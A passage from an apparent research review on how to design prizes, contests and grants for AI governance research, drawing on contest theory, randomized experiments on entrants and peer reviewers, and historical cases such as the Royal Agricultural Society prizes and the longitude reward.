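Other economists have argued for restricting entry to contests. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) started with a funder who can't see how hard researchers work. No court can verify how good their results are either, so a contract can't tie pay to effort or quality. Grants have the same problem. In a tournament, the funder promises a fixed sum to whoever does best. Because the funder has to pay somebody, it gains nothing by claiming the work was poor.

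Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) describe the model in *Acquisition Reform*. In each period, a firm can pay a fixed cost to draw one innovation at random from a range of possible values that everyone knows. At the end, it submits its best draw. The firm's best plan is to keep drawing until an innovation reaches a certain value. Taylor concluded that open entry isn't optimal, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows.

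*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) corrects that conclusion, finding that Taylor's derivation left out one effect of an extra rival. It reports that another team found the same omission independently. An extra rival reduces everyone's chance of winning, which discourages effort, but also makes it riskier to settle for a mediocre draw. When draws are cheap and limited in number, entrants respond to new competition by becoming choosier, up to a point.

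If entrants can make as many draws as they like, the only effect of adding entrants is to discourage each one. Each entrant stops at the first draw in the top *Nc*/*W* of the range, where *N* is the number of entrants, *c* the cost of a draw and *W* the prize. Suppose the prize is $20,000 and trying out an idea takes $100 of an entrant's time. With ten entrants, each stops at an idea in the top 5%, after about 20 tries. With a hundred, each stops at an idea in the top half, after about two. Total spending is $20,000 in either case. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winning entry's expected quality is 0.9967 with two entrants, 0.9955 with ten and 0.9950 with 100, so smaller fields do very slightly better. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that when the funder also sets the prize optimally, two entrants are best however quality is distributed.

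A deadline can reverse this. More entrants can be better if each has time for only a few draws and a rare entry is worth far more than all the others. Their example is Operation Warp Speed, which funded several COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel. An essay contest with a two-month deadline may be another, if one paper in a hundred matters more than the other 99.

All versions of this model, though, assume that a researcher knows exactly how good each draw is. Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's predictions on 103 people, probably mostly undergraduates given how they were recruited, who paid to draw random numbers between 0 and 999. Average behaviour was close to the theory, apart from some overspending in long contests with many competitors. But the subjects saw the value of each draw on a screen. Someone on their fifth argument about how to slow an intelligence explosion may not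 know whether it is better than the fourth, in which case they can't follow a stopping rule. The judges may not know either.

A funder that wants a small field needs a way to choose who gets in. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) proposes selling the places when researchers differ in ability. It favours an auction in which everyone pays what they bid, whether or not they get a place. The best-qualified researchers have the most to gain from entering, so they bid the most. Two entrants can be enough, since each then has a real rival and a decent chance of winning.

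Models of contests differ on whether to charge a flat entry fee because they make different assumptions about what one more entrant contributes. In the model of *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (2012), where people enter only if they expect it to be worthwhile, charging every entrant a small fee works better than free entry, and subsidising entry doesn't raise the expected quality of the best submission. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, found that higher submission costs can increase the total output of a winner-take-all contest. Terwiesch and Xu, by contrast, found that the best entry fee for ideation projects is zero when only the best entry counts.

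The same uncertainty affects how hard people try. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* finds that effort can rise with the number of contestants if very lucky draws are common enough, and laboratory and field experiments support this. *The Ponds Dilemma*, which models how people choose between contests, finds that more able people are not always more likely to enter the one with larger prizes.

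For a strategic question, fees and auctions would probably keep out people the funder wants to attract. Both methods depend on entrants knowing how good they are and having money to spend. A graduate student with the best idea in the field may have neither the confidence nor the money, and finding such people was the main reason to prefer a prize to a grant. Terwiesch and Xu suggest a gentler method, with a first round that is open to everyone and takes little work, followed by a second round for a few. A funder could ask for two-page outlines and invite the five best entrants to write full papers. Each finalist would have a one-in-five chance of winning and good reason to work hard, but the judges would have to predict from two pages who would write a good paper.

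### One prize or several

The best-known result on dividing prize money comes from Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*. In their model, each entrant knows their own ability but not that of the others, and the funder wants as much total effort as possible. Moving money from first prize to second encourages weaker entrants, who now have a chance of winning something, but the strongest entrants try less hard because they lose less by coming second. A single prize is best if each extra hour of work is no harder for an entrant than the last, but several prizes can be better if each extra hour is harder.

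Most people who enter AI essay contests have other jobs. They can put the first ten hours into an entry on spare evenings, but the next fifty cut into sleep or paid work. When extra hours become harder to give in this way, several prizes can draw more effort than a single large one.

In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search model, how the prize money is split hardly matters. When entrants can try as many ideas as they like, their behaviour depends only on the average prize and the last-place prize. Ten entrants competing for $20,000 try about 20 ideas each whether the money goes to one winner or four, since the average prize is $2,000 either way. If the funder instead gives all ten $500 for taking part and leaves $15,000 for the winner, entrants try only 15 ideas each, and total spending on research falls to $15,000.

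All of this assumes that the judges rank the entries correctly. *Optimal Contest Design*, by Letina, Liu and Netzer, models a funder who sees effort only through a noisy signal, and finds that the best contests spread the rewards in the least competitive way that still works as a contest. Strategic questions offer a further reason to split the money. If a panel can tell the top ten essays from the rest but not the best from the fifth best, awarding a single large prize depends on a distinction that the judges can't make. Five equal prizes would give the best essay a better chance of winning one, and the models above suggest that effort might fall only slightly.

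### Problems that may have no solution

Entrants may not know whether the problem can be solved. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) models this situation. Entrants start out equally confident that a solution exists, and each failure lowers that confidence. The funder chooses how to divide the prize and how much to tell entrants about each other's progress.

Suppose five teams are trying to work out what job a data centre is running from readings taken outside it. They start with a credence of 50% that it can be done, and if it can, each team has a 10% chance of finding the method in any given month. If the funder announces any success at once and three months pass without an announcement, each team knows that all 15 monthly attempts have failed. Its credence drops to about 17%, and it may well give up. If the funder announces nothing, each team knows only about its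 own three failures, and its credence is still about 42%.

But secrecy can discourage teams, because one that hears nothing may worry that a rival has already won and give up. Halac, Kartik and Liu found that if the first to succeed takes the whole prize, the funder does best to announce success immediately. If instead everyone who succeeds by the deadline gets an equal share, a late success still earns money, so the funder can keep successes secret without driving teams away. Under some conditions, secrecy with equal shares produces more innovation than a winner-take-all prize with immediate announcement.

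The result is useful for verification technology, where judges can test a method on jobs they ran themselves. It is much less useful for a question like how governments should share control of an AI system that does most research. The model needs a definite moment at which the problem is solved, and that question has none, so entrants learn little from a rival's silence. Even so, if entrants might abandon a hard question because they think nobody else has made progress, it may be better for an organiser not to publish how many entries have come in.

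### Rewarding what judges can measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides time between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their paper is about pay in general, not contests, but it fits strategic questions better than most contest models do. If the employer pays for results on the measurable tasks, the worker spends less time on the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time teaching curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't cover.

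Suppose a researcher has 40 hours to spend on an essay about the speed of AI progress. Without a prize, she would spend 25 hours checking whether her assumptions still hold when a million AI researchers are at work, because she wants to be right, and 15 hours writing. Judges notice good writing but can't tell how carefully she checked, so when there is a prize, every hour she moves from checking to writing improves her chance of winning. A $2,000 prize might lead her to move five hours and a $20,000 prize fifteen, so the larger prize would produce a better-written essay with a worse answer.

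A contest on *r* would have the same problem in a less obvious form. Judges can test how well an estimate fits the past but not whether it holds under much faster growth, so entrants would work on the fit and neglect the extrapolation. Terwiesch and Xu suggest paying the winner a share of the value created, which would help if the value of strategy papers could be measured. The nearest substitute is to pay for a change in the funder's credence, but this still rewards persuasion if the funder is easily persuaded.

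Holmström and Milgrom show that when an important task can't be measured and people will do some of it unprompted, it can be best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for results. A grant comes close to a fixed wage. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for grants on strategic questions, but it depends on choosing people who care about getting the answer right, so Wright's point about what the funder knows applies here too. The argument is weaker if entrants expect to publish, because other researchers will read the essay, and someone who wants a career in the field has a reason to check her assumptions even if the judges won't.

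Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. A funder interested in a speed limit on AI progress, for example, could therefore reserve prizes for the parts of the question that judges can check, and pay other people a salary to work out whether the limit is a good idea.

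## Experiments on entrants and judges

Economists and conference organisers have tested parts of contest theory by assigning people or entries at random. This gives them a comparison group, which evaluators of a prize usually lack. If chance decides who competes for one large prize and who for ten small ones, each group shows roughly what the other would have done under different rules. None of the experiments concerned AI governance. The entrants wrote software or ran imaginary lemonade stands, and the judges read machine learning papers or medical research proposals.

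### One prize or ten

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) tested how a funder should split its prize money. They ran a weekend contest in the Mexican state of Baja California with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a life sciences company. Entrants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access expensive medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up made up 132 entrants: 93 individuals and 39 teams of two or three.

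After registration closed, the researchers randomly assigned half the entrants to a contest with a single prize of $15,000, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes ranging from $6,000 to $600 and totaling $15,000. Three judges scored each submission from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which group it came from.

About a third of entrants in each group submitted something, so the single prize did not put people off. Submissions to the single-prize contest ranked almost 25% higher for novelty. They also ranked about 15% higher overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no clear effect on the other four criteria. A single prize likely encourages risk-taking because a safe idea that comes fourth earns nothing, whereas it would earn $900 in the contest with several prizes.

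The comparison of quality is based on only about 42 submissions, as six judges read 21 each and every submission had three readers. In a sample that small, an effect has to look large to be statistically significant, so the true effect on novelty may well be smaller than 25%. Teams were also about 50% more likely to submit under the single prize, while individuals were equally likely to submit under either scheme. The single-prize submissions therefore included more from teams, which tended to score higher for novelty anyway. That can't fully explain the difference, because single-prize teams also scored 24% higher for novelty than teams in the other group.

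Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes. Since they had signed up before learning how the money would be split, the experiment can't show how many people would stay away if the funder announced a single prize from the start. It also can't show, from one weekend, whether the losers would enter again, which matters to a funder who wants to draw people into a field.

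Novelty was also easier to judge here than it would be in an essay contest on AI governance, where an entry can be novel just because it makes a new mistake. Entries counted as novel if they differed from products already on the market, and the judges, who included managers at technology companies, knew that market.

### Paying people to explore

A researcher who tries an untested approach will probably do worse at first than one who improves a familiar approach. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) studied which pay schemes lead people to explore anyway. They ran laboratory experiments at Harvard Business School with 379 people, most of whom managed a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose a location, price, colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit.

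Everyone started with a letter from the stand's previous manager, who had only tried the business district and described a decent strategy for it. The best location was the school, but it needed cheap, sweet, pink lemonade instead of expensive, sour, green lemonade. Someone who moved there and kept most of the old recipe would earn less than before.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five pay schemes.

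| Pay scheme | Found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| The last-ten-rounds scheme, but the game ends halfway if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with a small payment if the game ends halfway | 65% |

People who earned a share of all profits mostly stayed in the business district and adjusted the recipe. Those on a fixed wage moved around more but were less systematic, and only 55% of them kept careful notes, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. (The gap between the fixed wage and the ordinary profit share was small enough that it might be due to chance.)

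The most successful scheme closely resembles an inducement prize with a distant deadline. It paid nothing for the first ten rounds and then rewarded the final results, so a seller who tried a bad idea early lost only time. Failed drafts don't count against entrants for an ordinary prize either. But the lemonade sellers gave up about an hour and received $10 for turning up, while someone who spends six months on a paper has to pay rent in the meantime.

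The fixed-wage result is weak evidence against Holmström and Milgrom's case for paying a fixed wage when judges can't measure the most important part of a job. The computer measured profit exactly, so the experiment left out the problem that a fixed wage is supposed to solve. Their argument also needs workers who care about the result, and few people care much about selling imaginary lemonade.

The two schemes that could end the game halfway are relevant to the two-round contests that Terwiesch and Xu suggested. If judges eliminate people based on a two-page outline, entrants may choose an idea that already looks good in outline, just as the lemonade sellers stayed where they could count on a profit. The experiment gives some reason to pay eliminated entrants something, although the effect it found depended on a profit threshold that people could reach without exploring.

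A newer study aims to check these results. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, an entry in the public AEA RCT Registry of economics trials, describes a study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that uses the same lemonade task and the first three pay schemes. The entry gives a start date of March 2025 and an end date of April 2026, but still lists the trial as ongoing and reports no results.

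### Letting people choose how to work

Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, asked whether people work harder when they can choose between competing alone and working in a team. They recruited 1,040 developers on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and gave them ten days to write an algorithm for NASA that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The kit had to be small and light but cover enough emergencies that a mission would not have to turn back.

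The researchers ranked the developers by skill and paired neighbours in the ranking. They randomly chose one member of each pair and let that person decide whether to compete alone or in a team. The other member got the same arrangement without being asked. The two groups were therefore equally skilled, but only one had chosen how to compete. Everyone competed in virtual rooms of 20, either individually or in four teams of five.

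Developers who chose to compete alone reported working 14.9 hours on average, compared with 6.6 hours for those the researchers assigned to compete alone without asking them. In teams, the difference was smaller (11.6 hours compared with 9.0), and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

The gap of more than eight hours among solo competitors is surprisingly large. About half of the developers who were asked preferred to compete, so about half of the unasked group probably did too. If those people had worked 14.9 hours each, the unasked group would have averaged at least about 7.5 hours, but it reported only 6.6. Either everyone who disliked competing did almost nothing, or being asked made people work harder whatever they preferred. Boudreau and Lakhani tested the second explanation on the developers who had no preference and estimated an effect of about zero. But the margin of error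 was nearly nine hours in either direction, so being asked could still account for much of the gap.

In some rooms, the best performers also shared $1,000 in cash. The cash raised effort by about nine hours a person, both among solo competitors and in teams. For a room of 20 solo competitors, that is roughly 180 extra hours for $1,000, or less than $6 an hour. In Tullock's model, the total value of entrants' effort never exceeds the prize, so if their time were worth $50 an hour, the whole room would have put in at most 20 hours. Some of these developers were students or lived in countries with lower wages, and many probably enjoyed the work or wanted to do well in front of their peers. People who write about AI strategy may have similar motives, so a modest prize could buy more work than the model predicts.

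Longer hours and better work seem to have gone together in this experiment. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials on innovation policy, summarises a later analysis of the same experiment, which found that a preference for competition doubled problem-solving performance. The cash prize had an effect of the same size, while sorting people by skill changed performance by only about 5%.

A funder can't assign researchers to contests, so the people who enter are likely to be those who enjoy competing, and they may work hard. But others will stay away. Even on a website devoted to contests, 35% of those asked clearly preferred to work in a team, and the share among policy researchers could be higher. Allowing teams to enter is an easy way to attract some of them, and in the Mexican contest teams responded especially well to a single large prize.

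Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, also used random assignment to study how 2,775 contestants in 755 algorithm contests responded to additional rivals. Most performed worse when they had more rivals, as many of the models predict, but the most skilled performed better. A funder who cares only about the best entry therefore has less reason to worry about a large number of entrants than the average response suggests, if the judges can identify the best entry.

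### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on whether judges can do so comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review each of about 10% of the submissions, chosen at random. At least three reviewers normally read each paper before a more senior researcher recommended a decision.

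Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, conclude that a different committee would have replaced about half of the papers the conference accepted. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and they put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept between about 40% and just over 60%.

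The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on 882 papers. One committee accepted 206 and the other 195. Both accepted 99, so once again about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of all papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate.

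Some of the disagreement was mild. When the chairs surveyed people who had handled papers with split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline, and only 7% that the other committee had been right. The experiment may also have added to the disagreement, because some authors replied carefully to the more favourable set of reviews and neglected the other. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

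The conference accepted about a quarter of its submissions, whereas a prize may go to one entry in a hundred. The closest comparison to prize winners is the papers that the committees recommended for special presentations. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Random picks would have produced about one match. When one committee recommended a paper for a special presentation, the other rejected it 48% of the time, barely less than the 51% for other accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them, since a committee also considers how many people a talk would interest. Judges of an essay prize probably consider how many people an essay would interest, too.

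A low disagreement rate can be misleading when there are few winners. If two panels each choose one winner from 100 essays and pick different ones, they still agree that the other 98 should lose. Their disagreement rate is 2%, although they disagree completely about who should get the money. Similarly, the NeurIPS committees disagreed about whether to give a paper a special presentation for only 5.8% of papers, yet almost 90% of one committee's choices were missing from the other's list.

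Two committees could also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would be perfectly consistent but useless. To see whether reviewers had picked papers that later proved influential, they counted citations seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have somewhat more citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

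They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and bad at ranking strong ones. The first conclusion seems right, but the second may be a little harsh. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a relationship between scores and citations is harder to find within a narrow range. Citations also measure popularity, not just merit. Even so, a contest judge who has thrown out the weak entries has to choose a winner from the same narrow range.

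### How judges treat new ideas

Adding more judges partly averages out their disagreements, but not a bias they share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a bias in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition asked for new ideas about a disease of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 scientists from the school, some from outside the field, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score out of ten. The evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

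Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points across the range of closeness in the experiment. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. The researchers attribute it to experts noticing more of a proposal's flaws. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests. They also thought experts' rankings were more meaningful than those of a larger, less expert group, especially for the best proposals.

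When a panel mixes specialists with generalists, an essay's score can depend on which judges read it. Suppose an economist and a former diplomat both score an essay on the returns to software research. The economist may see problems with the data and give it a 6, while the diplomat misses them and gives it an 8. If each essay goes to different judges, an entrant could win because none of its judges knew the subject well. Having the same people score every essay would only partly help, since an economist would still be tougher on economics than on treaties.

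Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, though a little novelty helped. The effect of high novelty was about as large as that of closeness. According to an earlier version of the study, Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. In a field of 100, that is a drop of four or five places, which hardly matters if the funder supports the top 30 but would keep the best proposal from being funded if it supports only the winner.

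The evidence for a bias against novelty is weaker than the evidence about expertise, because researchers can't randomly make a proposal novel while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues used statistical controls instead, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals might really be worse on average, which is plausible because most new ideas are bad. A funder who wants the occasional brilliant idea should still worry about judges who mark down everything unusual.

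Together with the Mexican contest, this suggests that a single large prize could encourage entrants to take risks that the judges then penalise. Novelty was one of the Mexican judges' five criteria, which probably protected the unusual entries. An essay contest could also make novelty a criterion, or let each judge save one essay from elimination regardless of what the other judges think.

### Choosing one winner from a hundred

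The scores from NeurIPS make it possible to estimate how often a panel would pick the best entry. Cortes and Lawrence separated each score into three parts: the opinion shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

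Suppose a contest attracts 100 essays and the common part of the judges' scores measures true quality. Quality and personal opinion then each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. On average, the best essay is 2.8 points better than a typical one and the second best is 2.4 points better, so the judges have to detect a gap of 0.4 points to pick out the best essay.

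When a single judge compares two essays, the difference between the personal parts of the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.6 points (1.13 × √2). That is four times the gap between the best and second-best essays, so the second-best gets the higher score about 40% of the time. Averaging the scores of three judges lowers the standard deviation to 0.9, but the second-best essay still scores higher about a third of the time. Many of the other essays also have a chance of beating the best one. The approximate results for the whole field of 100 are as follows.

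| Judges per essay | Chance that the best essay wins | Winner's average quality, in points above a typical essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 2.7 |
| Perfect judging | 100% | 2.8 |

With three judges, the best essay wins less than half the time, and two such panels would choose the same winner only about a quarter of the time. But the winner is usually good, scoring on average only about 0.4 points below the best essay.

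How much judging errors matter depends on how value is distributed among the essays. If an essay's usefulness rises steadily with its quality, a panel of three judges does nearly as well as a perfect panel. If one essay in a hundred could change a government's policy and the rest would change nothing, a panel that misses that essay 60% of the time loses much of the contest's value. The loss is only partial, because the author can still publish the essay elsewhere. About a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues.

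Hiring ten judges for every essay would cost $100,000 at the earlier rate, compared with $30,000 for three. A funder could get most of the benefit for less by having three judges read everything and seven more read only the top ten. In this example, the best essay reaches the top ten more than nine times in ten, and the judging costs $37,000. A funder could also give five equal prizes. With three judges, the best essay would win one of them about four times in five, twice its chance if there were only one prize. This requires no extra reading, but each winner gets only a fifth of the money.

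Neither remedy works against a bias that all the judges share. Suppose the best essay is also the most unusual one, and every judge marks it down by half a point for that reason. The penalty is larger than the 0.4-point gap, so the second-best essay would usually win even with 1,000 judges. The common part of the NeurIPS scores may contain such biases, because Cortes and Lawrence could measure only how far reviewers agreed, not whether they were right. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too optimistic.

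### From software and science to policy essays

The experiments on entrants used tasks that lasted an hour, a weekend or ten days, and participants got quick feedback. The lemonade sellers saw their profit after every round, and TopCoder scored each piece of code almost as soon as a developer submitted it. Exploration worked in the lemonade game because someone who moved to the school could see profits rise. An essayist gets no such signal, and with more freedom could go further in the wrong direction.

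The results on motivation probably carry over better, because whether somebody prefers to compete or to work with others has little to do with how a computer scores the result. A contest on AI governance would probably also attract people who enjoy contests, and some entrants would probably work for far less than their usual wage. The size of these effects is much less certain. An entrant's enthusiasm may not last the weeks it takes to read enough about arms control to say something new, whereas a developer can test an algorithm in an evening.

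Judging is likely to be harder for a governance prize than for NeurIPS, where reviewers have similar training and most papers contain proofs or experiments that they can check. If half of the variation in NeurIPS scores is personal opinion, the share could well be higher for essays that combine forecasts, law and moral argument. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a hint that judges of governance essays may disagree more, because their work is closer to recognising an ethical problem than to checking a proof.

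Five judges from the same circle might also agree more than the NeurIPS reviewers did because they share credences, and their agreement could be mistaken for reliability. A panel drawn from both AI companies and universities would probably split more often, but the funder could then see where the result depended on a judge's prior views.

An organiser can measure some of this without running an experiment. If several judges independently score every essay before discussing any of them, the organiser can separate the scores into common and personal parts, as Cortes and Lawrence did, and publish the result along with the winners. Scores submitted after a discussion are less useful because it is hard to tell whether the judges agreed from the start or the most confident one persuaded the others.

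## Historical and statistical studies of prizes and grants

The entrants in those experiments worked for ten days at most. Studying what a prize does over years requires records of who entered, who won and what people worked on afterwards. But funders tend to offer prizes for problems that already look promising, and committees tend to honour subjects that are already growing, so output might have risen after a prize even without it. How useful a study of these records is to a funder depends mostly on how it accounts for this.

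### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Victorian agricultural prizes are one of the better comparisons. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which gave prizes for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other machines at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards. The Society published its list of prizes a year before each show, and its engineers tested the entries. At ploughing trials they measured how hard the horses had to pull, using an instrument the Society's consulting engineer had invented for the purpose.

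In most years the Society put more money into whatever it thought most needed improvement, which makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. By the mid-1850s, however, it had more entries than its engineers could test, and from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes over a three-year cycle. Machines for tillage and drainage came first, then those for growing and harvesting crops, then those for preparing crops and cattle feed. If patents for harvesting machinery rose whenever its turn came, the prizes probably contributed, since inventors' ideas are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence.

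Brunt and colleagues sorted British patents into categories by the words in their titles and compared the number of patents in each category between years with more prizes and years with fewer, allowing for trends. In the rotation years, an extra medal in a category was associated with 8% more patents, and a gold medal with 12 to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. To filter out trivial inventions, they separately counted patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year. A gold medal was associated with 23% more of these, but that estimate became unreliable once they allowed for the cash offered at the same time.

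Over the whole century, they found no detectable effect on patents. They trust the rotation years more, because at other times the Society might have favoured "hot" technologies. But that bias would make the other estimates too high, so it cannot explain why they are close to zero. Perhaps the Society favoured technologies that were lagging, which would hide a real effect, or perhaps prizes worked better when inventors had longer notice. The rotation result could also be partly luck. It rests on ten categories of machine, too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable, and the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years they studied.

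Brunt and colleagues also acknowledge that inventors who knew the rotation could have held an invention back until its category's turn. If a category would normally produce 30 patents a year, and two inventors in each of the two off years waited for the prize year, the counts would be 28, 28 and 34. The prize year's count would be 21% higher than the others without any extra inventions. That difference is larger than the estimated effect of a gold medal on all patents.

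Brunt and colleagues found less evidence that prizes moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice in the rotation years, only 95 switched category, and the prizes had no clear effect on the odds of switching. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. They think inventors across the whole trade learned from the prize list which improvements were worth making. The rise among non-entrants could have had another cause, although the rotation makes it hard to think of one.

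Judging cost the Society far more than the prizes did. Its trials were estimated in 1878 to cost £2,000 a year, while its cash awards averaged less than £150 a show over the century, at 1871 prices. Cost was a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

### The longitude reward and other famous cases

Advocates of prizes more often cite the longitude prize of the century before. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine a ship's longitude at sea and created a Board of Longitude to run the scheme. John Harrison eventually built a timekeeper that was accurate enough. The economic history *Solving the longitude puzzle* argues that such clocks, known as marine chronometers, changed shipping routes, the expansion of the British Empire and where cities grew. The problem was clearly worth solving, but these effects don't show how much the reward contributed to the solution.

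Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, compiled a new dataset of chronometer inventors. They argue that the longitude prize attracted key inventors, that the Board of Longitude's progress payments helped pay for research, and that patents, which many of the inventors also took out, encouraged them to disclose their methods. Progress payments work much like grants, so the longitude prize was partly a grant programme.

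The evidence that the Board of Longitude's money attracted people to the problem is weaker than the story suggests. *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas 2015, draft) reports that the timing of the progress payments did not systematically affect entry or patents, and that patents increased after the Board's era, as makers refined the chronometer. The payments may still have kept a few people working who would otherwise have run out of money. But there was only one Board and one reward, so historians cannot compare the results with what would have happened without a prize.

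Harrison's case also shows that a numerical criterion can still lead to a dispute. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the Board confirmed in February 1765 that his timekeeper had met the strictest limits in the 1714 Act. It recommended paying him £10,000 once he had explained how the device worked, and the rest, minus earlier payments, once other makers could produce similar ones. The Harrisons thought they had already earned the full reward and that the Board had changed the rules. Many people still take their side, but the legal analysis *Law and Longitude* finds the Board's reading of the statute reasonable. A navy has little use for a timekeeper that only one man can build. The Act's accuracy test did not settle whether Harrison had to show that others could build his timekeeper, and a prize for "useful" research on AI governance would leave far more unsettled.

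Khan argues in *Inventing Prizes* that the standard cases, including the longitude reward, are historically inaccurate and potentially misleading. One of her examples is the French government's supposed purchase of Louis Daguerre's patent on photography in 1839, which economists cite as proof that a state can buy an invention and give it away. She points out that Daguerre never had a French patent and got his money by lobbying. *Procuring Promising Provisions* (Billington and Lane, 2025), a study of how the British state obtained inventions for its navy, still mentions the buyout of his patent.

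Her objection matters because famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the longitude reward because somebody solved the problem, and they forget the rewards that nobody claimed. Prizes look less effective in larger samples. *Prestige and Profit*, Khan's study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors with something valuable to sell typically took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so it could choose only among unpatented ones.

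The Agricultural Society avoided this by letting inventors hold a patent and also win a prize. A funder of AI policy research can lose good entrants in a similar way. Someone with an unusually good model of AI progress could sell it to investors or use it inside an AI company, so a contest that requires publication might attract only models with no commercial value.

Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that prizes are best at promoting refinements and poor at producing revolutions. The farm machinery prizes fit this fairly well, since the Society often asked for improvements to existing machines. If the same holds for research, prizes should be better at improving estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, than at finding the next concept that everyone turns out to need.

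### Medals, money and reputation

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals did more than cash, but their evidence on entries, as opposed to patents, is mixed. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and adding one medal with 12% more. In the rotation years, a gold medal seemed to raise entries by 144%. But the Society often offered gold medals and cash for the same machines, and controlling for the cash reduces this estimate to about 11%, which could be due to chance. The gold medal still has a large effect in another version of the calculation, so the conclusion may be right, but the effects of the two rewards can't be separated cleanly using these records.

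They also found that the number of cash prizes mattered more than their value. Doubling the number was associated with 23% more entrants, while higher values were associated with slightly fewer. They take this to mean that inventors wanted an endorsement and cared little how much money came with it. Another explanation is that the Society offered separate prizes for separate machines, such as £50 for the best portable or fixed steam engine and £25 for the best drain plough. A category with twice as many prizes would often have covered twice as many kinds of machine, and would have drawn more entries for that reason alone.

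Still, inventors can't have entered mainly for the cash. The prizes were worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the manufacturers agreed that even winners did not recover their expenses. But winning was good advertising, so a firm could earn back its costs from later sales. Entrants for modern prizes also spend more than the prize is worth. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent a total of more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, far more than Tullock's model predicts.

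A medal is only worth having if people trust the judges. The Society paid out about three quarters of the prize money it announced, because judges could withhold an award when no entry was good enough. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal for machines that bound sheaves of corn from every entrant, including the American inventor Cyrus McCormick, whose reapers were then the best in the world. They gave it to him a year later for an improved version. Brunt and colleagues think this strictness raised the reputation of the awards. Farmers could also watch the machines at the show and see for themselves whether the judges' decisions were sensible.

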